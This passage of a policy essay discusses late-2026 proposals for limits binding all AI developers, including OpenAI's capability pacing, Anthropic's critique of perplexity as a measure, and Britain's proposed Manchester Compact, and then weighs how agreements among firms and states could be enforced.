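### Proposals for common limits

Two leading developers have begun to discuss limits that would bind all developers. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

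An agreement of this kind needs a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options, so lower numbers are better. Developers already calculate perplexity, and a single number is easier to write into an agreement than a description of dangerous abilities.

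Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected the limit to push developers towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model through trial and reward and can make it much better at tasks without making it any better at predicting text. The limit would then favour developers that rely on methods whose gains perplexity does not measure, and the most capable model might be well within the limit.

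OpenAI's proposal resembles the pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. That pacing works only if each firm can tell whether the others are complying, so Kaplan's objections concern an essential condition. He took a useful step by publishing the figures, but a company gives up far less by releasing numbers once than by holding back a model.

On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a broader one, calling on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek what he calls a Manchester Compact, as his office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. These are principles, so any effect on which developers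 prosper would depend on the laws and purchasing rules that followed.

Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before the British AI law that a parliamentary committee requested in September, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December). Waiting may be sensible for Britain, because most leading developers are American and a British law would have limited influence over them. But if every government waits for the others, developers will face no new rules.

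### Agreements among firms and among states

A few firms under the same legal system should find it easier to agree than states do. Most frontier developers are American and answer to the same courts. If they made a pact, the government could turn it into law, then fine or close any company that broke it. Firms also have less to lose by trusting a dishonest rival, because a firm may lose its business, whereas a state may fear conquest. Their employees also have professional loyalties beyond their own companies. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Defense Department, even though OpenAI stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion.

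States can still reach agreements under anarchy. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles and let each other's inspectors verify it. But in 2019 the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating, and no court could decide who was right or compel either side to comply. A company that broke a legally binding pact could not escape its obligations so easily.

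The law can also obstruct agreement. American antitrust law forbids competitors to restrain trade unreasonably, and a pact to withhold better products might look like an illegal cartel. Companies that lose an antitrust case can owe three times the damage they caused. States that limit their weapons face no such danger. Congress could exempt a safety pact, but a government that fears China might refuse to exempt it, or to enforce it if it slowed American developers too much. Washington would be most likely to support a pact while it believed that American developers' lead over Chinese developers was longer than the delays the pact imposed. Once that lead shrank, the pact would probably survive only if the two governments also reached an agreement.
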